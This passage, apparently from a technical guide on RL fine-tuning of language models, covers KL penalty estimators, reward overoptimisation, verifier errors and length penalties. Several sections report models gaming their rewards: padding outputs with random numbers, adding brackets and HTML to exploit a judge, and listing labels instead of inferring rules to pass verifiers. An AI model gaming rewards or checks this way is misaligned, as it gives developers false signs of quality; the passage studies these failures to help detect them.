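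The comparison used the same beta for both configurations, but that doesn't guarantee that the penalty constrains the policy equally in each. Scores fell as beta rose in both configurations, and the swapped divergence stayed lower with k3 in the loss. Part of the gap could therefore arise because k3 in the loss is a stronger penalty at the same beta. Shah and colleagues measured the swapped divergence and the policy's entropy to explain the gap, and concluded that neither explains it directly.

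A further check, at a beta of 0.1, used the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient. All the unbiased configurations beat using k3 in the loss alone. Using k1 in the reward alone gave the best results on maths, and using k3 in both places gave the best results on the out-of-domain tests.

Tang and Munos had found a smaller difference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with a beta of 0.001 and plotted training reward against divergence from the reference model. Using k3 in the loss and using a correct token-level gradient gave similar curves, while using k1 in the loss led to the most divergence at a given reward. They think the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the two directions of KL hardly differed, as in the 0.55 column of the table.

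They also tested a case with a large divergence by training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The correct gradient reduced the divergence, but k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. The two papers are compatible, since Shah and colleagues used betas at least 50 times larger and scored the models on separate test questions. For a short run with little drift, the choice between the two stable configurations probably matters less than the choice of beta. The choice of configuration deserves more attention in a long run.

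### Later tokens and group normalisation

In a long response, an early token affects how much the policy diverges from the reference model later. If the opening words commit the policy to an unusual method, most of the divergence may come hundreds of tokens afterwards. When the KL penalty is a term in the loss, its gradient accounts for the divergence at each token but leaves out that token's effect on later divergence. Tang and Munos call this a partial gradient at best, and in their imitation experiment the divergence fell faster when they included the effect on later tokens.

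A penalty in the reward can include that effect, but GRPO's group normalisation causes another problem. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO's expected update follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the success rate, rather than the gradient of $p$ itself. This multiplies the task signal by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 7 for one it solves 2% of the time. If the trainer subtracts the KL penalty before normalising, the penalty changes the group's mean and standard deviation and is rescaled too.

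The effect is largest on prompts that every rollout solves, because the rewards there differ only in the KL penalty. Beta then cancels, as the weight of any other shaping term would, so halving it doesn't change the advantages.

Yao and colleagues instead compute the advantages from the verifier's rewards alone. They then subtract from each token's advantage beta times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. An early token is therefore penalised for later drift as well as its own, and normalisation does not rescale beta. On maths problems, in their main large-model setting, this method gave higher pass@16 and less drift than the usual penalty in the loss. They also report that training collapsed when they included the penalty in the reward before normalisation.

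Shah and colleagues got good results with k1 in the reward, but they did not divide by the standard deviation in their on-policy experiments. Standard GRPO does, so their results don't show that putting k1 in the reward is safe there.

### How the penalty becomes a bonus

All these estimates assume the trainer samples tokens from the same distribution it uses to score them. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that common generation settings break this assumption. Top-k sampling, for example, draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens. The measured KL can then become negative on average, and subtracting a negative penalty adds to the reward.

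Suppose the reference model gives token A a probability of 0.6, token B 0.3, and fifty rare tokens 0.1 between them. The policy learns to give A 0.3, B 0.2, and the rare tokens 0.5 between them, in the same proportions as before. Top-$k$ sampling with $k = 2$ draws only A and B, 60% and 40% of the time. The text barely changes, but both tokens are now less likely under the policy than under the reference model. k1 is −0.693 for A and −0.405 for B, so its average over sampled tokens is −0.578, although the true divergence is +0.516. With a beta of 0.05, the policy receives a bonus of about 14 points over 500 such tokens, far more than the one point for a correct answer.

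In this example, k3 would average +0.222, less than half the true divergence. That value is positive and plausible, so a team that logs only k3 would see no sign of the fault.

A minimum response length has a similar effect, because the sampler suppresses the end-of-sequence token until the response is long enough. Hugging Face recommends plain sampling for PPO, with no top-k or top-p filtering and no minimum length. A sampling temperature other than 1 also makes the sampling probabilities differ from the scored ones, unless the trainer applies the same temperature when it scores the tokens.

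A small negative average KL estimate may be noise, but a large one that persists usually isn't. In the forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, a user posted a TRL warning that the KL had reached −5529.82, which might be a precursor to failed training, and that suggested checking the generation settings. The user tried several fixes without success, including setting a minimum length, which Hugging Face lists as a cause of negative KL.

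### When only the KL term is left

A falling KL curve can also be misleading. Mukherjee, in *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the distance from that length, and the loss included a KL penalty with a beta of 0.001. The model soon began filling its 256-token limit with random numbers. All eight responses to a prompt then had the same length and reward, so every advantage was zero.

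The divergence was high by this point, and the KL penalty was the only part of the objective that training could still improve. The logged KL dropped quickly and stayed near 0.05 for the rest of the run, while the reward stayed flat. Someone looking only at the KL curve might have thought the model was recovering. If 0.05 is a per-token average, the divergence over 256 tokens was still about 13 nats.

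This was one run with a small model, but the same thing can happen in any GRPO run where the task rewards are equal within a group. A plot of the share of such groups would have shown it.

### Whether RLVR needs the penalty

Many recent RLVR recipes avoid these problems by dropping the penalty. DAPO argued in 2025 that removing it lets the policy explore further and saves the memory a reference model would use. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement".

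Lambert gives two further reasons. Verifiers are much harder to overoptimise than reward models, so the policy needs less protection from a faulty score. And in agents that use tools over 20 or more turns, the damaging drift is between the policy being trained and the slightly different one that generated the rollouts, which staying close to the starting model doesn't directly address. In his group's terminal-agent runs, instabilities grew beyond 10 turns and were absent below 5. Newer methods therefore compare the two policies and leave out tokens whose probabilities differ too much between them.

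He also cites Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards solutions near the starting model even without a penalty. They also found that the divergence from the starting model predicted how much of its earlier skills a model forgot, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. This is another reason to log the divergence even when a run doesn't penalise it.

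The best evidence for keeping the penalty comes from asynchronous training, in which the sampler runs several updates behind the policy to save time. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, with a beta of 0.005 and three levels of delay. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. The result was the same for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. This support is empirical, since none of the four configurations gives an unbiased gradient when rollouts are stale.

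Their results with fresh rollouts suggest the opposite. Smaller betas gave better scores on maths, and the run without a penalty did best when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of code.

For RLVR with fresh rollouts and a reliable verifier, the evidence therefore supports using a very small penalty or none. With stale rollouts, a penalty is worth testing, although these experiments don't compare it with the newer methods that limit drift from the sampler. As a compromise, some recipes use a small penalty. An example configuration for reasoning models in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets beta to 0.001. If the trainer sums the divergence over each response, the penalty for a drift of 50 nats is only 0.05 points.

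### Four facts to report

*What Broke & Why* recommends recording the estimator and its placement for every run. Beta and the reference model belong beside them:

- **Placement:** whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss, and, for a penalty in GRPO's reward, whether the trainer subtracts it before group normalisation.
- **Estimator:** k1, k2, k3 or another formula, with the sampling settings that produced the rollouts.
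- **Beta:** its value and any schedule, and whether the trainer sums or averages the divergence over tokens. For 1,000-token responses, the same beta is 1,000 times stronger with a sum than with an average.
- **Reference model:** which checkpoint it is, and the steps at which the trainer replaced it, if any.

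## Checking a rising reward against an independent score

Even after a team removes the shaping terms from its curve, the remaining task reward is only a proxy for quality. A reward model generalises from a limited set of human choices, and a verifier checks only what its program tests. Training reinforces any response that scores well, even if the score is wrong. Overoptimisation begins when further training raises the reward but an independent measure of quality stalls or falls.

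Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of a policy's answers, and 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. Later it accepts 70%, and 30% of those are wrong. The reward has risen by ten points, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 54% to 49%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the general condition. If $p$ is the share of answers the verifier accepts and $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. It falls whenever

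$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as wrong answers replace right ones among accepted answers, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers are accepted.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a team cannot tell from the training record alone whether this is happening, even if it logs every response, probability and gradient. Training uses only the verifier's marks, so the log would look the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong, and an alarm computed from it would go off equally often in both cases. The proof assumes a monitor with no other knowledge of the task, so it does not apply to a mathematician who reads a sample of the responses.

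### Choosing the second score

The second scorer should play no part in training, which rules out any scorer that the team used to filter prompts or choose checkpoints. In RLHF, a second reward model is the cheapest option. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second was lower than the first. Such a gap is good evidence of overoptimisation, but agreement is weaker evidence of quality, because two models trained the same way on similar data can make the same mistakes.

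A judge from another model family is usually more independent, and human raters more so. The team can save checkpoints during training, sample responses from each to the same held-out prompts, and ask the judge to compare them with the starting model's responses. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, showed their judge every pair in both orders, because judges can favour a response for its position. With their 256 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a move from 50% to 54% could be noise.

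Two of the paper's authors also labelled 200 pairs by hand. They agreed with each other on 78% of the pairs and with the judge, GPT-5-nano, on about 75%. The policy's win rate was 70.0% and 71.5% according to the two authors and 68.5% according to the judge. The judge agreed with each author nearly as often as they agreed with each other, although labels from outside raters would have been stronger evidence.

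### The gold-score experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters is expensive, because someone has to rate responses from many points in many runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. (This is a different team from the Gao and colleagues who tested step rewards.) The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these labels to train and validate smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to optimise a policy against a proxy while tracking the policy's gold score.

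They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which doesn't train the policy but samples $n$ responses from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses, as ranked by the proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model also makes errors, even though it is the fixed standard for measuring the proxy's.

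Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed simple curves. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the fitted formulas are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where the starting policy scores zero and each method has its own α and β. (This β is a fitted constant, not the KL coefficient.) The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n$ = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

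The peak of the reinforcement learning curve is where its derivative is zero:

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, $d^*$ is $e^2$, or 7.39, so the gold score reaches its peak of 1.48 at 55 nats. The table also includes a proxy score that grows as $0.6d$.

| KL (nats) | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
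|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.39 |
| 400 | 20 | 12.0 | 0.02 |

The peak is broad, so the team doesn't need to stop at exactly the right step. Between 25 and 100 nats, the gold score stays within 0.1 of its maximum while the proxy score doubles. But under this formula the gold score returns to zero when $d$ reaches $e$ times its value at the peak, whatever the coefficients. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would then lose its entire gain by about step 2,700.

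Larger proxies and more preference data raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

A gap between the two scores doesn't always mean that more training will do harm. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises at half the proxy's rate and never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the policy writing responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy that learned to prefer longer answers can keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

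### What the KL penalty did

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the gold score followed the same curve against KL divergence from the starting policy, but the run settled earlier on that curve, an effect they call "akin to early stopping". At the same divergence, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no measurable gain in gold score, so the gap between the two scores was wider. A team that watched only the proxy score would have thought the penalty made training more efficient.

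Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, which slows its drift from the starting model even without an explicit penalty.

### The square root of KL and heavy tails

The proxy scores in this experiment grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, as the rewards in Anthropic's RLHF experiments had. Anthropic's explanation is that a small change to the policy alters the expected reward in proportion to the size of the change, and the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size.

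The same relation holds for larger changes if the reference model's rewards are normally distributed. Let their standard deviation be σ and the KL coefficient be $b$. Reweighting responses by $e^{r/b}$ raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/b$ and costs $\sigma^2/(2b^2)$ nats, so the gain is

$$\Delta r = \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}}$$

A gain of ten standard deviations requires 50 nats. A straight line on this plot therefore shows how efficiently the policy gains reward, but is not evidence that the reward is accurate.

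The relation does not hold if the rewards have a heavy tail, meaning the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference model writes a response with a mistaken score of 1,000 once in a million attempts, and one with a mistaken score of 1,000,000 once in a trillion. Raising the first response's probability to 1% adds ten points to the average reward and 0.08 nats to the divergence. Raising the second's to 1 in 100,000 also adds ten points, but only 0.00015 nats. If the tail continues in this way, a policy's average reward can rise without limit with almost no divergence, while nearly all of its responses stay the same.

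*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves this result in general. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward at near-zero KL divergence from the starting model but have no better true quality than that model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the KL penalty works, and weakening it lets true quality rise indefinitely, provided quality has no upper limit.

This failure appears unlikely with current open reward models. The researchers used two such models to score 30,000 random token sequences each, and one of them to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Scores for the Llama responses were roughly normally distributed, but one model's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. A policy that wrote the best one 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by about 13 nats and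 the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The proof also shows only that harmful policies exist, and training may never find them.

Light tails make the fall in the gold-score experiment harder to explain, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause a fall. The paper's preferred explanation is that a proxy's errors depend on quality, so responses that exploit them also tend to be worse. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models have heavier tails than the open ones.

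Teams can watch for heavy tails by plotting the highest raw score in each batch alongside the average. In the example above, with 512 rollouts per batch, the million-point response would appear only about once every 200 steps, but it would raise that batch's average by nearly 2,000 points.

### Comparing runs at equal KL

A team can plot the independent score against the square root of KL, with one point per checkpoint, to see whether a change to training improves quality or only stops the policy earlier. The two runs in the invented example below use the same reward model.

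| Step | Run A: KL | Run A: reward | Run A: independent score | Run B: KL | Run B: reward | Run B: independent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 600 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.90 | 9 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 16 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

At step 1,000, run A has twice the reward of run B and a lower independent score. That comparison is unfair to A, which has moved much further from the starting model and is past its best checkpoint. The team can compare the runs more fairly by estimating A's scores at B's KL of 16 nats. The square root of 16 is 4, two thirds of the way from 2 to 5, so A's independent score there was about 0.50 + ⅔ × 0.40 = 0.77. Its reward was 2.0, the same as B's. B is therefore 0.23 points better at equal KL and equal reward. If B had also scored 0.77, the two runs would have been on the same curve, as the penalised and unpenalised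 runs were in the gold-score experiment.

Both runs need the same starting model, KL estimator and sampling settings, and the divergence should be summed over each response. Equal KL is a poor basis for comparing different optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached a similar result to best-of-$n$ sampling at a far higher KL, and a policy can also drift in ways that affect neither score. To choose a model for release, the team should compare the best checkpoints from each run, regardless of their divergence.

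### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues found that reference resets worked better than a weaker KL penalty, and resets improved this curve in their summarisation runs. According to their gold reward model, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's summaries beat the human-written references in 78.1% of comparisons with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty. Resets also helped a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model (76.4% against 68.5%) and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (70.2% against 54.1%), but not a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.0% against 82.5%).

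Their explanation is that mistaken rewards often form sharp peaks. If a judge overrates an answer because of oddly arranged brackets, changing the brackets slightly can lose the reward, whereas a good answer usually stays good when slightly reworded. Near a sharp peak, small changes to the policy cause large changes in reward. In their runs with resets, the gradient shrank late in each stage, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses.

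Gradient regularisation penalises the squared size of the gradient. At each step the trainer computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the weights so that the gradient shrinks. In one experiment this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

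The table compares the methods on general instructions (AlpacaFarm, win rate against reference answers) and school maths (GSM8K, accuracy).

| Test and model size | Before RL | No regularisation | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
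| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with a rule-based reward, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | not reported | 75.7% |
| GSM8K with a language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | not reported | 67.8% |

The last row shows how far reward can diverge from quality. The judge had access to the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5, yet training without regularisation cut accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. In similar runs with a smaller policy, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, and the policy learned to add unnecessary brackets and HTML tags.

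The AlpacaFarm results also qualify the finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping. These runs all used early stopping, and the penalty still improved the win rate at every model size. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, algorithm and settings differed from those in the gold-score experiment. A team should therefore test the penalty on its own task.

Gradient regularisation did best in every row of this table, with its strength tuned for each model size. It was slightly worse than resets when the reward model was most accurate. The AlpacaFarm judge, GPT-4.1-nano, also supplied the preferences used to train the reward models, so a policy that exploited the judge's biases would have scored well.

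In the runs where the policy exploited the language-model judge, the gradient grew when the exploitation began, so the gradient's size is a warning sign that takes little compute to check. But this size comes from the training record, so the limit that Moya and colleagues proved applies to it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward could have a broad, flat region that is wrong, and their method might then steer the policy towards it.

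### Bounded rewards and false plateaus

Another remedy limits how much reward a response can earn. Fu and colleagues subtract the reward model's score for a reference response from its score for the policy's response, then pass the difference through a sigmoid:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the predicted chance that a person would prefer the policy's response. The curve is steepest when the two scores are equal, as they roughly are at the start of training, and flattens as the policy's score rises further above the other. The bound also stops very large rewards from destabilising the value model in PPO.

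In the main experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained for one pass through the data. Its length-controlled win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, was 0.1% with the raw reward and 70.8% with the sigmoid. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average gave a win rate of 0.0%, probably because the limits rose with the average.

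These figures are from the end of training and overstate the difference between the best checkpoints. Fu and colleagues say the sigmoid did little to improve peak performance and mainly kept the win rate high for longer. It had less effect with GRPO, which has no value model to destabilise, and on Qwen3-4B, which didn't collapse even with the raw reward. Bounding the reward can also remove important information. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore very large gains and losses if its rewards were bounded.

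The sigmoid makes the training curve harder to read. If the policy's lead over the reference response grows from 0 to 2 points, the plotted reward rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If the lead grows from 4 to 8, the reward rises only from 0.982 to 0.9997. Training then appears to have converged even though the raw score has gained another four points and quality may be falling. If the policy has converged, the raw score and the KL divergence will also be level.

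Fu and colleagues use the plateau as a signal to stop, because the win rate was high when the plateau began in their experiments. This is sensible, but continuing because the run looks stable is riskier, particularly with GRPO. If two rollouts have leads of 4 and 8, their bounded rewards differ by less than 0.02, but group normalisation still gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. The reward curve therefore looks flat even though the sigmoid has not slowed the change in the policy.

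### When a verifier's reward misses the skill

Verifiers can be overoptimised too. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with a two-stage verifier. A program compared each answer with the known one, and a small language model rechecked any answer the program rejected. They then fine-tuned the small model to judge better. On ordinary responses the program had rejected, its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

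The best checkpoint trained with the better judge averaged 55.6% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the original judge and 55.0% for the program alone. After about 450 iterations, the training reward diverged from an independent score by GPT-4o. In further tests, empty characters and garbled text could easily fool verifiers that write out their reasoning. Tests on ordinary responses seldom include such tricks, but a model can find them during training. GPT-4o had agreed closely with human markers only on ordinary responses, so a team should also read some of the answers on which GPT-4o and the training judge disagree.

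The program alone had the opposite weakness. More than 99% of the answers it accepted were correct, but programs of this kind rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and a larger share when stronger models wrote the answers. If true accuracy rises from 60% to 65% while the share of correct answers that the program accepts falls from 95% to 86%, the reward falls from 57% to 56%.

A verifier can also work as written but fail to test the intended skill. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies tasks in which a model should infer a rule from labelled examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, often listed each example's label instead of stating a rule, and the verifier accepted these lists because it checked only the labels. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained with RLVR, did not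 do this. The two groups of models differ in many other ways, so the comparison suggests that RLVR encourages the shortcut but does not establish it.

Researchers disagree about how much damage wrongly accepted answers do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one view in which RLVR tolerates them and any cheating comes from the base model, and another in which training amplifies the cheating. The type of error may explain part of the disagreement. If a verifier accepts a random 20% of wrong answers, a policy with accuracy $a$ earns $0.2 + 0.8a$ on average and can raise its reward only by becoming more accurate. If it accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, the policy can earn full reward by including it.

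Auditing a random sample of accepted answers can reveal both kinds of error. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If 1% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. Audits should continue throughout training because the policy may start exploiting the reward late. Moya and colleagues also used audit results in training, which reversed a fall in correctness in their language-model experiment. A team that does this needs to audit a separate set of answers for its independent score.

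## Length penalties and length bias

Training often changes the length of a model's responses, which can change the reward curve even if the answers get no better. In RLHF, the reward model may give longer responses higher scores, although nobody intended it to. In RLVR, developers often add a penalty for long responses.

### Reward models that prefer long responses

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this preference on three data sets: WebGPT, with 19,600 human comparisons of answers to general questions; Stack, with 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with 40,000 pairs of chat replies that a model wrote to be helpful or unhelpful. For each set, they trained a reward model, then used PPO to optimise a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against it.

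To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, they grouped responses by length into 20-token buckets and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after training. Suppose that before training, short responses score 0 and long ones score 1. If training raises the share of long responses from 20% to 80% and adds 0.05 to the score at each length, the average reward rises from 0.20 to 0.85. Only 0.05 of that 0.65 gain is improvement at equal length, and the rest comes from the shift to longer responses.

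| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Longer responses accounted for about 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 47% on Stack and 73% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is uncertain, because few responses after training were as short as those before it. Tripling the KL coefficient kept response lengths closer to those before training. The share of the reward gain that remained when comparing responses of equal length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD.

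The last row of the table comes from runs that replaced the reward model with a formula, $1 - |L/L^* - 1|$, where $L$ is the response length and $L^*$ is a target of 120 to 250 tokens. This reward doesn't measure quality, yet it matched the learned reward models to within two points. The judges were language models that simulate human annotators, and they may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only runs on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference by discouraging repetitive padding, since the length-only win rates fell to 53% and 51% without it. Beating the starting model is therefore weak evidence that the reward model in an RLHF run learned anything deeper than length.

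The preference data were only slightly skewed toward longer responses. Always choosing the longer response agreed with the labels 56% to 63% of the time. The reward models exaggerated this skew. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation on WebGPT, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Balancing worked better on Stack, where the resulting policy wrote shorter responses than the starting model and beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57% of comparisons.

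These percentages describe small reward models from 2023 and shouldn't be assumed to hold for current ones. A team can easily repeat the test by sampling eight responses to each of a few hundred prompts and correlating length with score within each prompt. AlpacaEval now also reports a length-controlled win rate, which Fu and colleagues used to test their bounded reward. It estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's response if both responses were equally long, so a policy should gain little by only writing more. This corrects for length bias in the judge but not in the reward model, so a training curve can still include a length bonus that the evaluation removes.

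### Four penalties and what their curves plot

Deliberate length penalties have four common designs. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $M$ be the maximum length.

**A hard cut-off** gives a reward only if the correct answer appears within the limit:

$$r = c \ \text{ if } L \le M, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SIRI*, used this form because it has no penalty coefficient to tune.

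**A soft overlength penalty** starts at zero and grows over a window of $W$ tokens before the limit. In *DAPO* (2025), the penalty begins at 16,384 tokens and reaches its full size at 20,480. DAPO scores answers as +1 or −1 and subtracts up to 1 for length. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) points out that with task rewards of 0 and 1 the penalty must be halved to keep the same relative weight:

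$$r = c - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{L-(M-W)}{W},\,0,\,1\right)$$

A developer who forgets the half gives a correct answer at the limit a reward of zero, the same as a short wrong answer.

**A fixed charge per token** has the form that *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) proposes. Subtracted from every response, it gives

$$r = c - \alpha\,\frac{L}{M}$$

**A relative penalty** compares each correct response with the other correct rollouts for the same prompt, whose lengths have mean μ and standard deviation $s$. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use

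$$r = c\left[1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\mu}{s}\right)\right]$$

where σ is the sigmoid function.

The table shows the results of the four formulas for correct answers of three lengths, assuming a limit of 8,000 tokens, a window of 2,000, an α of 0.4, and correct rollouts whose lengths have a mean of 4,000 and a standard deviation of 2,000.

| Design | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 7,000 tokens | What the average reward plots |
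|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | 1 | 1 | 1 | The share of responses that are correct and within the limit |
| Soft overlength penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | Accuracy minus a charge for responses near or over the limit |
| Fixed charge per token | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | Accuracy minus a multiple of the average length |
| Relative penalty | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Accuracy times a nearly constant factor |

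A fixed per-token penalty is the easiest to remove from a reward curve. Suppose the penalty is 0.4 times the response length divided by 8,000. If accuracy stays at 70% while the average length falls from 6,000 tokens to 3,000, the reward rises from 0.40 to 0.55. Adding the average penalty back gives 0.70 at both points.

The soft penalty should be logged separately, because it depends on how many responses fall in the window. *ReSPO* (2026) plots "penalized training accuracy", which is the DAPO reward rescaled so that an unpenalised correct answer counts as 1 and an unpenalised wrong one as 0. A value of 0.5 could mean 50% accuracy with no penalties, or 75% accuracy with responses that lose half the maximum penalty on average. The value can fall as low as −0.5 when wrong answers are also too long.

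### Why a relative penalty hides the saving

The relative penalty has the most misleading curve, because a model can become perfectly accurate and much more concise without either fact showing. Take four correct rollouts of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. Their mean is 5,000 and their standard deviation 2,236, so the standardised lengths are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With an α of 0.4:

| Tokens | Sigmoid | Reward |
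|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 8,000 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Every answer is correct, but the average reward is 0.80. Now suppose training shortens the responses tenfold, to 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens. The mean and standard deviation of the lengths also shrink tenfold, so the standardised lengths don't change and the average reward is still 0.80. The reward curve stays flat even though the responses use 90% fewer tokens.

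If the lengths are spread symmetrically around their mean, the sigmoid's symmetry makes its values average one half, so the average reward is accuracy times $1-\alpha/2$. Uneven lengths change this only a little. For example, three correct responses of 1,000 tokens and one of 9,000 average 0.81 rather than 0.8. A plotted reward of 0.56 therefore means an accuracy of about 70%, and a reward of 0.8 means about 100%. Anyone who reads 0.8 as "80% solved" will keep training to improve accuracy when there is almost no room left for improvement.

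A close relative of this design in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the standardised length without a sigmoid. Standardised values average exactly zero, so this penalty never moves the average reward for a prompt, whatever happens to the lengths. (The same paper gives overlong responses a reward of −1, which does show on the curve.)

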